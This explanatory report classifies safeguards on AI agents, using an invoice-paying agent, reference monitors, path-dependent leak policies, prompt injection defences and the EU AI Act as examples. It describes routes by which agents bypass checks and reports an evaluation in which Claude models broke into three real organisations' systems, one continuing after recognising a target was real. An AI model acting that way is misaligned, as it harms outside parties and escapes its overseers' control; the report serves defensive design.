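# Structural, Procedural and Detective Safeguards in Layered AI Governance

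## Four kinds of safeguard and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or payment interfaces. A safeguard is anything people put in place to make a specified harm less likely or less severe. Safeguards on an agent range from a line of code that rejects a request to a manager who has to sign a form. Organisations usually rely on several at once, an approach called defence in depth, so that the harm happens only if every safeguard fails. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the prevailing approach to AI risk, because no single safeguard has proved sufficient. Whether several safeguards protect better than one depends on how each fails, so it makes sense to sort them by how they fail.

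Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads incoming email, queries the customer database and pays supplier invoices. Two things could go badly wrong. The agent might pay a fraudulent invoice, such as a convincing bill from a supplier that doesn't exist. Or it might send customer data outside the company, for instance by pasting records into a reply to a stranger. The company has four safeguards. Its payment interface, the software through which the agent orders bank transfers, refuses any payee who is not on a list. A second person has to approve each new payee before the name goes onto that list. A log records what the agent does, and an employee reviews it every day. Every payment waits 24 hours, during which the finance team can cancel it.

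One question separates the four: what must go wrong for this safeguard to fail?

The payee list is a structural safeguard, which is a limit built into code, permissions or hardware that prevents the agent from carrying out a forbidden action while the limit holds. It fails only if the limit has a flaw. For example, the interface might compare suppliers' names but ignore their account numbers, or the agent might be able to reach the bank without going through the interface. Otherwise, the interface blocks any transfer to a payee who isn't on the list, whether the agent has misread an invoice or a forged email has misled it.

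The second approver fails in a more ordinary way, when a clerk in a hurry adds the payee alone or the colleague approves without looking. A procedural safeguard is a required step, or order of steps, that works only if the people or agents bound by it follow it. Computer security had a word for a similar idea well before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object. They say its purpose is to make a person stop and judge whether anyone needs the access, which discourages abuse.

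A detective safeguard is a record or monitor that reveals a harmful action but does not itself block it. A log, for example, can fail because the harmful event is never recorded or because nobody reads the entry. Even if the log works perfectly, a fraudulent payment stands unless someone can still stop or reverse it.

The 24-hour hold is an escape option, a way to stop, undo, leave or hand over once something has gone wrong or seems about to. An escape option fails if it is missing (there is no cancel button, or nobody has the authority to press it) or if people reach it too late. Suppose the reviewer opens the log at nine each morning. If the agent orders a fraudulent payment at 9:05 on Monday, the reviewer can see it at 9:00 on Tuesday, only five minutes before the money leaves. If the agent orders it on Friday evening and nobody works weekends, the money is gone by the time anyone looks.

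Against fraud, then, the log and the hold are hardly separate protections. The log is of no use without the hold, and the hold is of no use without the log unless the finance team learns of the fraud some other way. A layer can prevent the harm when the other layers have failed, and it may be a single safeguard or several that work only together. By that definition, the log and the hold make up one layer.

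The company is much less protected against the data leak. The payee list, the approver and the hold don't apply to email, and an email, unlike the payment, leaves at once. Only the log covers email, and the leak may be hard to recognise even there. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a database read is innocuous by itself but may be a leak when followed by an email to an outsider, and that inspecting either step alone doesn't reveal this. A count of safeguards therefore means little unless it refers to a specific harm. This company has four safeguards against the fraudulent payment but only the log against the data leak, and the log can't block an email.

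### Where the categories come from

Auditors and information-security specialists have long sorted safeguards, which they usually call "controls", by when they act. Preventive controls act before an incident, detective controls identify it, and corrective controls repair the damage. Engineers in process safety, which aims to prevent explosions and leaks at chemical plants, use a different scheme. An inherent measure removes the hazard, for example by keeping less of a toxic chemical on site. A passive measure, such as a wall around a tank, works without moving parts. An active measure has to detect something and respond, like a valve that closes when a sensor registers high pressure. A procedural measure is an instruction that operators follow.

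The auditors' scheme does not distinguish safeguards that block an action from those that depend on someone following an instruction. The payee list and the second approver are both preventive because they act before the payment. A company that replaced the list with the approver would still have "a preventive control", but its main risk would change from a software flaw to a person's mistake. The four kinds here take the detective category from the auditors and the split within prevention from the engineers. The escape option widens the corrective control to include stopping an action halfway and handing the work to a person.

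AI governance has no agreed taxonomy. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. They found the terminology inconsistent. For example, "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, referred to different actors and actions in different documents. They tried sorting the measures by stage of risk management, by the life cycle of the AI system, by actor, by risk, and by whether the measure targets the model or human behaviour. They ended with four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered all but 16 of the measures. One of the four, "operational process", includes both post-deployment monitoring and incident response, so the company's daily log review and its 24-hour hold would probably fall into the same category.

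Other schemes divide safeguards differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes prevention, recovery and foundational controls. It classes logging as foundational but detecting a failure as recovery, so a log and the person who reads it fall into different categories. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts measures into training interventions, deployment interventions, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. The word "control" also varies in scope. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in organisations, notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US standards institute NIST count policies and procedures as controls, but it concentrates on technical mechanisms.

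None of these schemes seems mistaken. They serve people who want to know who is responsible for a measure, or at what stage of a project to consider it. But judging whether several safeguards might fail together requires knowing how each one fails, and most of these categories group together safeguards that fail in different ways.

In this report, "structural" refers only to technical limits. This is close to the usage of *The Two Boundaries* (2026), where "structural governance" means an architecture in which every action of an AI system, from a database write to a sent message, has to pass a boundary that enforces a policy. The paper claims mathematical certainty for the enforcement but not for the policy, and it leaves accountability, legitimacy and democratic participation outside its scope. Elsewhere in governance, the word often refers to institutions. Saeri and colleagues, for example,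 use "formal organizational structures" for things like boards and their oversight roles. A risk committee may be valuable, but it is not a structural safeguard in this report's sense, even if it is a permanent part of the organisation.

### Three borderline cases

Definitions like these look neat as long as the examples are chosen to fit them, so it is worth trying some that don't.

Suppose the company stops relying on its clerks to ask for a second approval and has the software require it. The payee list stays locked until two different employees have clicked "approve". Nobody can skip the second click, so that part of the rule has become structural, and it fails only through a flaw such as one employee having both logins. But the software can't make the second person look at the payee, so that part is still procedural. Kaptein and colleagues raise this concern about human approval in general,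 because a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may be providing oversight or may be a rubber stamp.

The records have the same gap. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes a purchasing agent, similar to the invoice agent, with a rule that a human must approve any purchase above an illustrative 5,000 euros. Koch lists an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and an unalterable approval log as evidence that the rule is working. All of these would look the same whether or not the human reviewed the purchase carefully before approving it.

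A monitor that can block actions is harder to classify. Software that checks every email an agent wants to send for customer data is detective if it only raises an alarm after the email has gone, but it can stop the email if it sits at the enforcement point, where a system checks proposed actions before they take effect. Koch similarly reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action while the agent is running, as opposed to an audit afterwards.

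The blocking monitor stops only what it recognises, whereas the payee list refuses every payee not on it, including those nobody has thought of. *AI-GRACE* warns that the detection such filters depend on may be imperfect. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a filter might catch an email that contains a social security number but be unable to tell that another email followed a read of a confidential database. They propose a monitor that calculates the probability that an agent's next action would break a policy, based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. Such a monitor could block the second email because of the earlier database read. Ordinary access permissions are the special case that ignores what the agent has done so far. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment to show how well the monitor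 would work.

The blocking monitor is best treated as a structural safeguard with a detective component. The block can fail if the email takes another route or passes unchecked while the monitor is down. The monitor can also fail as a log can, by missing the harmful event. Anyone who classifies it as structural and forgets that detection can fail will trust it too much.

The company also adds a written instruction to the agent's prompt, the text that tells the agent what to do: "Never pay a supplier who is not on the approved list." This safeguard is procedural, even though it sits in a configuration file next to the code, because it fails if the agent does not follow it, and nothing then stops the payment. Kaptein and colleagues say that an agent with such an instruction is statistically less likely to break the rule, but it may ignore or misinterpret the instruction, and an attacker may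 manipulate it into overriding the instruction. They make a similar criticism of checks that run as part of the agent's own code, since an agent that can write code can in principle bypass them.

Software developers already work with this distinction. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes "hooks", which are commands that a user defines and the program runs at fixed points. According to the documentation, hooks ensure that certain actions always happen, whether or not the language model would choose to perform them. Some hooks use a Claude model to judge whether a condition holds. The program still guarantees that the check runs, but the verdict is a model's judgement, so calling a mechanism a hook doesn't establish which kind of safeguard it is.

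The same rule can take the form of any of the four kinds of safeguard. The table shows this for the rule that the company pays only approved suppliers.

| Form that the rule takes | Kind | What must go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence in the agent's prompt | Procedural | The agent does not follow it |
| A line in the finance team's checklist | Procedural | Someone skips it |
| A check in the payment interface | Structural | The check has a flaw, or a route around it exists |
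| A daily report of payments to unapproved suppliers | Detective | The report misses a payment, or nobody reads it |
| A 24-hour hold on payments to unapproved suppliers | Escape option | Nobody can cancel, or nobody does so in time |

This freedom has limits. Koch asks whether software could enforce each requirement while the agent is running, which takes a precise rule and facts that are observable before the action. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" easily meets both conditions. The requirement that the same purchasing agent's ranking of suppliers be fair, explainable and contestable does not, and Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Engineers could move that requirement into the third row of the table only by replacing fairness with something simpler.

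### How the EU AI Act combines the kinds

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these four kinds of safeguard for "high-risk" AI systems, though it does not classify them this way.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use. A detective safeguard needs both a record and someone to review it. Article 12 covers the record and refers to monitoring duties elsewhere in the Act for the review.

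*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, which is a detective safeguard, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also have escape options, meaning they can disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and can use a stop button or something similar to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The law, too, allows one duty to take quite different forms, since the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, or do both.

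*Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, which is nearly the same list the auditors use. It requires technical solutions but doesn't name any action that a system must be unable to perform, so how much of the protection is structural depends on the provider.

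Articles 12 and 14 also work together on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under Union or national law. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the match. Together, the articles create a two-person rule and a record that should show when someone has skipped it. The wording seems to leave open whether software enforces the rule or staff simply follow it.

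None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review reports that the Annex III duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, and gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the uses concerned. Paying suppliers is not among those examples, so the invoice agent may well fall outside these articles, though its classification would depend on the details. Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date becomes subject to the Act's requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities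 are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

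## Structural safeguards: limits built into code

The company's payee list works because the invoice agent can reach the bank only through a payment interface that enforces the list. The agent can request any payment, such as 4,200 euros to a certain account, and the interface checks whether that account is on the list. If it is, the interface orders the transfer using bank credentials that the agent doesn't have. If it isn't, the interface refuses the request.

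Computer scientists call a component in this position a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Anderson (1972) and describes the monitor's work as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The monitor suspends the agent's request before it takes effect, works out what state the system would be in if the request went ahead, and lets the request through only if the policy allows that state. For a simple payee list, the monitor needs to check only the request. If the company also caps payments at 50,000 euros a day, the monitor has to keep track of what the agent has already paid, because a 4,200-euro payment that is within the cap at ten in the morning may exceed it by four.

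### What the checker needs

A reference monitor traditionally has to check every action, be safe from tampering by the programs it constrains, and be small enough for people to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the first requirement complete mediation. They applied it to normal operation and also to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an engineer may be tempted to switch a check off. With agents, the usual difficulty is that several routes can lead to the same effect. *The Two Boundaries*, by Alan McCann, gives the example of an agent with an email tool, a database tool and a web browser. A filter that inspects every outgoing email for sensitive data will still miss data that the browser sends out as part of a web address it requests. Similarly, the payee list covers all payments only if the payment interface is the sole route to the bank. If the finance team still has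 an old folder from which the bank collects payment files overnight, an agent that can write to that folder can bypass the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes a modern version of the problem. An agent helping a woman named Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record of the successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies only to the earlier draft. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if it relied on a morning check to pay a supplier that the finance team removed from the list at noon. The interface should therefore check the list when the payment goes out.

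To resist tampering, the monitor has to run somewhere the agent can't change. If the agent can edit the payee list, the list doesn't restrict its payments. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy check itself and could skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing the check. They add that even enforced compliance depends on the architecture, since an agent that can run code might bypass the check by starting new processes or contacting outside services directly. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems.

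The monitor must be small enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use doesn't expose its flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that nobody notices an improper access path during normal use, because normal users don't try improper access. People have to find such paths by reading the code. A programmer can read an entire payee check in an afternoon, but nobody can inspect a language model this way. A company that uses one as its checker therefore can't meet this requirement, whatever flexibility it gains.

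Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles concern what the monitor should permit. Under least privilege, every program has only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent may need to look up one customer at a time, but it has no reason to export the whole database. If the agent cannot export it, a successful attack would leak less. The principle is harder to apply when agents delegate to other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent should have only the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. If a clerk may spend 1,000 euros and the agent may normally spend 5,000, the agent may spend only 1,000 when it acts for that clerk.

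The other principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse anything that nobody has expressly permitted. The company could instead have kept a list of known fraudsters and allowed payment to everyone else. Both lists will contain mistakes. If someone leaves a genuine supplier off the payee list, the interface refuses a payment, the supplier complains, and the company fixes the list within days. But if someone leaves a fraudster off the fraudster list, the money leaves and there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

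### McCann's argument from Rice's theorem

The case for enforcement points was originally practical. McCann argues that for AI agents there is also a mathematical case.

1. Agents run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python.
2. Whether a program complies with a policy is a property of the program's behaviour. Two programs that always do the same things either both comply or both don't, however differently their authors wrote them.
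3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does.
4. Governance that tries to judge programs by their behaviour will therefore always leave a gap, so it should check declared actions instead.

Henry Gordon Rice published his theorem in 1953, and an example shows why it holds. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever pay an unlisted supplier. For any program X that makes no payments, one could write a new program that runs X and then, if X finishes, pays an unlisted supplier. Checking the new program would then show whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for any other rule about what programs do, provided some programs keep it and others break it.

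McCann's alternative is to separate computing from acting. The agent's code can run any calculation, but it cannot send an email or write to a database itself. It can only produce a "directive", a structured description of the requested action. A single boundary receives every directive, checks whether the agent has the required permission, and either performs the action or blocks it. An algorithm can make this check because a directive has a fixed set of fields, and the boundary doesn't have to predict what the program might do later. McCann compares this to a database, where a program submits a query and the database carries it out.

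He calls the result "coterminous governance", meaning that a system's rules cover exactly the actions it can perform. A companion paper contains 454 machine-checked theorems about it, which apply to a real system only as far as their assumptions hold for that system.

### How much of the argument survives

Rice's theorem limits what can be predicted about a program's behavior, but an enforcement point doesn't need to predict anything. The payment interface compares the account in each proposed payment with the list and refuses the payment if the account isn't listed. This works without determining in advance whether the agent will ever propose such a payment.

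According to *VIGIL* (2026), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor watching a run can enforce safety properties that a suitable automaton (a simple machine that updates its state after each step) can recognise. A safety property is a policy, such as "never pay an unlisted account", that a run can break only at a definite point and cannot repair afterwards. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds that if the monitor blocks a forbidden action by replacing it with a step that has no outside effect, a run that has complied so far still complies. Blocking is therefore a safe default for any safety property that permits anything at all.

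McCann extends the theorem to monitors that watch a program while it runs. He argues that unless someone limits which programs it watches, such a monitor can't always tell in advance that the next step will break a policy. This is true if the monitor has to predict the next action, but not if the agent must submit the action before taking it, as McCann's own boundary requires. He also grants that a monitor with the power to block actions is a governance boundary rather than a monitor in his sense, so the disagreement here is mostly about terminology.

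The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, even for checks made in advance. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that refuses every program it can't prove harmless. Such a checker would let no violation through, although it would also reject some harmless programs. An agent with a finite number of tools, inputs and steps also has a finite number of possible runs, which a computer could in principle check one by one. McCann accepts this but replies that there are too many. With three tools, a thousand possible inputs for each and ten steps, there are 3,000^10 possible runs, or about 6 followed by 34 zeros.

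McCann still offers a good argument against approving an agent's code in advance and then giving the agent free access to everything, and against watching an agent without being able to stop it. McCann's recommendation also still holds, but Saltzer and Schroeder had reached much the same one in the 1970s without Rice's theorem.

### What a guard cannot stop or see

Blocking also has limits unrelated to undecidability. One example is the rule that the company eventually pays every genuine invoice. No run breaks this rule at a definite point, because the payment might still come later. A 30-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, since a violation then happens on day 31, but a monitor that can only refuse actions still can't make anyone pay. Alglave and Cousot state the general point that a safeguard can suppress only the events the system controls. It can't suppress users' actions or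 changes in the outside world.

They also prove that a guard must make the same decision in any two situations that produce the same observation. Suppose an email from a long-standing supplier's address gives a new bank account. The supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have taken over its mailbox. A guard that receives only the email can't distinguish the two cases, so it must refuse both if it is never to approve a bad change. Alglave and Cousot show that the most permissive guard of this kind approves an observation only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that could have produced it. Such a guard therefore refuses more as its designers take more possibilities into account.

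The remedy is to give the guard more information, for example by having it query a service that confirms who owns a bank account. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a given number of such observation services can suffice is NP-complete, even when every situation is listed in a finite table, so no known method solves the problem efficiently for all large tables. A person could probably see at once which services the invoice agent's guard needs, but might not be able to for an agent with fifty tools.

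### The judgement moves into the policy

The payee list suits an enforcement point unusually well because software can determine whether an account is on it. With email, the enforcement point can easily check that the agent has permission to send a message, but it can't so easily check whether the body reveals another customer's address, which might be given as a description such as "the yellow house opposite your office".

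Someone has to write a policy that depends on what content means, and something has to apply it. If a classifier applies it, the boundary guarantees that the classifier runs, as with Claude Code's hooks, but not that its judgments are correct. McCann claims certainty only for the enforcement and writes that a structurally governed system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". He is more critical of content filters, arguing that no finite set of rules captures a notion like "private information" in ordinary language.

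The same difficulty arises for McCann's boundary as soon as one of its policies mentions private information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes it to the need to translate ordinary language into formal rules. Provable enforcement requires a policy in a precise language and, typically, a fixed set of actions, but agents receive their goals in ordinary language and put together new sequences of actions as they go. The paper still recommends moving enforcement out of the model and into a deterministic monitor. However, it notes that existing approaches typically use a language model for the translation and nobody validates the output, so the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be correct.

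The company can avoid part of the problem by restricting the messages the agent can send. It could allow the agent to write only to the address on file for the customer whose record it has just opened, and only by filling in a template. Software can check both conditions exactly. But the agent could then no longer answer an unusual question in its own words, and someone at the company has to decide whether the protection is worth that loss.

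### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Even a precise rule can fail to prevent a leak if it applies to each action separately. The invoice agent needs permission to read the customer database and to send email, so fixed permissions can't stop it from reading customer data and then leaking it by email. Removing either permission would prevent this leak, but the agent could no longer do its job.

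The monitor that Kaptein and colleagues propose also uses the agent's path, the steps it has taken so far. They write each policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent, P its path, s the proposed step, and Σ a record that the organisation shares across all its agents. The function returns a probability of violation. An ordinary permission depends only on A and the type of s, and returns either 0 (allowed) or 1 (forbidden).

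Their policy against data leaks uses the agent's path. Each source of data has a sensitivity level, and the monitor remembers the highest level the agent has touched. When the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the policy returns that level divided by the highest level on the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, with the product catalogue at 0 and customer records at 3. An email proposed after the agent has read only the catalogue scores 0, and the same email scores 0.75 if the agent has also read a customer record. The monitor needs to store only one number rather than the whole path, and the authors expect most practical policies to need only a few such values.

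When several policies apply to one step, the monitor combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of at least one violation if the violations are independent. It then lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent, for instance by pausing for human approval. As the paper points out, many mild scores add up under this formula. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which greatly overstates the danger if all ten are responding to the same fact about the email.

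The shared record Σ matters when the problem can't be seen in any single agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its permissions, so only a record that covers both can show that information may have crossed the barrier.

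The leak policy is too broad for the invoice agent, which routinely reads a customer's record and then emails that customer. Every such email would score 0.75. A better policy would have to compare the customer in the record with the recipient of the email, which is feasible as long as the agent handles one customer at a time. Once the agent has read forty records to prepare a report, the monitor again has to check what the text of the email reveals.

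The numbers are also provisional. Kaptein and colleagues say a score of 0.7 should mean a 70 per cent chance of a violation, but that calibrating the scores would take labelled records of agents' behaviour that don't yet exist at the necessary scale. Their reference implementation treats the scores as indicators of severity. The implementation comes from Kyvvu B.V., a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, and McCann is affiliated with Mashin, Inc. Both papers conclude in favour of the kind of system their authors' companies are building. Readers can check the arguments without trusting the authors, but the claims about practical benefit need outside evidence.

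### What the measurements show

McCann reports a median of 0.23 milliseconds for an action that goes through his boundary and 0.24 milliseconds for one that doesn't, over 50 repetitions, so the check adds almost no delay. Tallam reports decisions within microseconds. These results weaken the case for leaving out an enforcement point to save time, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it would stop. Tallam leaves a test of the full system on a live agent benchmark to future work.

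CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design that addresses prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an incoming email. As Tallam describes it, CaMeL derives the flow of control and data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted data can't redirect it. If an employee asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoices, CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent opens any of them. An invoice containing a request for the customer list can't add a step to that plan. The payee list is still necessary, because an invoice can contain a false amount or account number.

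*Tether* (2026) presents a monitor for coding agents, which are difficult to monitor because they can run arbitrary commands on a computer. Tether infers what an agent is doing from the requests that programs make to the operating system, rather than relying on the agent to declare its actions. It then applies policies that take earlier actions into account. Properties of these policies have been verified in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. On two benchmarks, Tether caught every violation and wrongly flagged between 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of harmless runs.

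At that rate, a company whose agent completes 200 harmless tasks a day would see roughly five to ten false alarms, which seems tolerable if someone is available to handle them. However, the false alarm rate and the perfect detection rate both cover only runs whose actions Tether can model. The result is encouraging evidence that a monitor can enforce path-dependent rules on actions it can model, but it does not show how much of an agent's work involves other actions.

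### A limit that was not in place

Structural safeguards work only if the limits actually exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that a limit the company relied on was missing in some of its own tests. Anthropic had asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

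The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its own cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

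OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in their isolation, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was open all along. Better engineering might have removed the flaw in OpenAI's case. In Anthropic's case, no proof about the environment's design would have helped, because the running environment didn't match it.

The missing limit also affected the other safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it adds to released models, because it wanted to measure the models' own capabilities. It describes that practice as safe only if the environment contains the model, and it believes the usual safeguards would have blocked what happened. The models were also wrongly told in the prompt that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. One of the three models stopped once it concluded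 that its target was real. Another recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

Fail-safe defaults offer some protection against this sort of mistake. If an environment has no connection until someone deliberately opens one, a misunderstanding is more likely to produce a test that doesn't run, which somebody will investigate within the hour. An unwanted connection doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and this one went unnoticed for about three months.

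Reviewing past runs is a poor way to find such an error. Only six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment would probably have exposed the connection immediately, and Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The company with the invoice agent can run a similar test at almost no cost by ordering a one-cent payment to an account of its own that isn't on the payee list and checking that the interface refuses it. It should repeat the test whenever anyone changes the interface, the list or the agent's permissions.

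## Procedural safeguards: steps that must be followed

The one-cent test can't show whether the accounts on the payee list belong there. If a clerk adds a fraudster's account, the interface will pay the fraudster, as designed. The second approver is responsible for keeping such accounts off the list.

### Who must follow, who checks and who can make an exception

A limit in code applies to anyone who runs into it. A procedure needs people in particular roles: somebody has to follow it, somebody has to notice when they don't, and somebody usually has the power to excuse them. It is easy to write a rule without settling who checks or who grants exceptions, and then the answer tends to be whoever is in the office. For the invoice agent, the company might fill the roles like this:

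| Procedure | Who must follow it | Who checks | Who may grant an exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before an action: an employee approves each new payee | The agent, and any clerk who adds payees | The approver | The finance director, in writing |
| Separation of duties: nobody approves a payee they entered themselves | Clerks and approvers | An auditor who compares the two names | The finance director, who must tell the auditor |
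| Staged release: a new version of the agent handles only office supplies for a month | The team that maintains the agent | The head of accounts, from the month's errors | The finance director |
| Fixed protocol between agents: the invoice agent hands a bill to the bookkeeping agent only with an order number and proof of delivery | Both agents | The bookkeeping agent, which should refuse an incomplete handover | A named employee, never an agent |
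| Company rule: no new version goes live until it has rejected every fake invoice in a test set | The managers who want the launch | Whoever runs the tests | The board |

An approval rule requires someone to approve an action, and separation of duties requires the approver to be someone other than the requester. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a careless clerk's mistake gets through only if the approver misses it too. Two AI agents in these roles would satisfy the wording of the rules, but if both agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that misleads one may well mislead the other.

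A staged release limits how much damage a bad version can do before someone notices. Anthropic used one in August 2026 when it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks the user's permission before it runs commands or modifies files. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous) makes most of those decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new default applied to individual and team subscribers from 14 August, while enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for their whole organisation. Staging a release is worth the delay only if someone checks the results of each stage before starting the next.

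Claude Code also has a protocol for delegating work between agents, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it over, because the second agent would otherwise treat the main agent's instruction as the user's own request. When the results come back, it reviews everything the second agent did. The classifier can refuse the outgoing task, which is a structural safeguard because the task is never sent. If the results look suspicious, it just attaches a warning, which is procedural because it helps only if the main agent heeds it.

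Koch offers a way to avoid leaving out roles. A designer writes each control as a list of seven items: who acts, what kind of action they take, what it affects, under what condition, what decision follows, what evidence remains, and who is accountable. The designer would have to name an owner for the rule about purchases above 5,000 euros before anyone could use it. However, the list does not include who may grant exceptions, and in practice that person can matter more than the owner.

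### What a person can judge

Cases like the supplier's new bank account are the best reason to have procedures. A guard that sees only the email must refuse the change even if it is genuine. An employee can phone the supplier on the number in last year's contract, remember that the firm recently merged with another, or notice that the invoice is for a delivery to a warehouse that closed in spring. She can use such facts even if nobody predicted that they would matter. Kaptein and colleagues, who generally favour automated policies, concede that a person who sees everything an agent has done so far can exercise judgement that no policy function can replicate. Koch likewise makes escalation to a human the default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions.

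A procedure is also quick to change. Suppose the bank warns its customers on Thursday morning about a wave of fake bills from cleaning firms. By noon the finance director can tell everyone to hold all cleaning invoices until someone has called the office manager. Programmers would need longer to write and test the same rule, and by the time they finished, the fraudsters might have switched to fake bills for window repairs.

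The same director can withdraw the instruction with one email on a busy afternoon.

### Approving a new supplier

Suppose the agent receives a bill for 4,200 euros from a cleaning firm that the company has never paid. It finds a matching entry in the office calendar and asks an employee to approve the firm as a payee. The employee sees the firm's name, the account number, the amount and the agent's two-line summary. She can click "approve" in four seconds. A proper check might take ten minutes, because she would have to look up the firm in a public register, ask whether anyone came to clean and call a number that doesn't come from the invoice.

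Kaptein and colleagues consider this sort of approval useful but raise three objections to treating it as a complete solution.

Having an agent ask a person to check every task doesn't scale. If the agent completes 200 tasks a day and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take more than 33 hours, the work of over four full-time employees. A company that bought the agent to save work won't hire four people to watch it. If one employee spends an eight-hour day only on these checks, each request gets less than two and a half minutes.

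The violation may also come before the request. While trying to verify the invoice, the agent may have answered the supposed cleaning firm's questions and included customer records in its reply. Even if the employee then correctly refuses the payment, the customer data has already left the company.

A series of harmless-looking steps can also lead the approver to the wrong decision. A fraudster posing as an existing supplier might first ask the agent to update a contact number, which needs no approval, and then announce a new bank account two weeks later. The approver rightly calls the number on file to check the change, but the call reaches the fraudster.

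Kaptein and colleagues reply that approval is a step a governance system can call on, and that most of the design work lies in the policy around it: when to ask, what to show the approver, and what the approval permits. In the invoice company, the policy could require approval only for new payees and changed accounts. Checking six requests a day properly would take an hour. The request could show that the supplier's phone number changed two weeks ago. The approval could cover one account and one payment rather than everything the supplier sends afterward.

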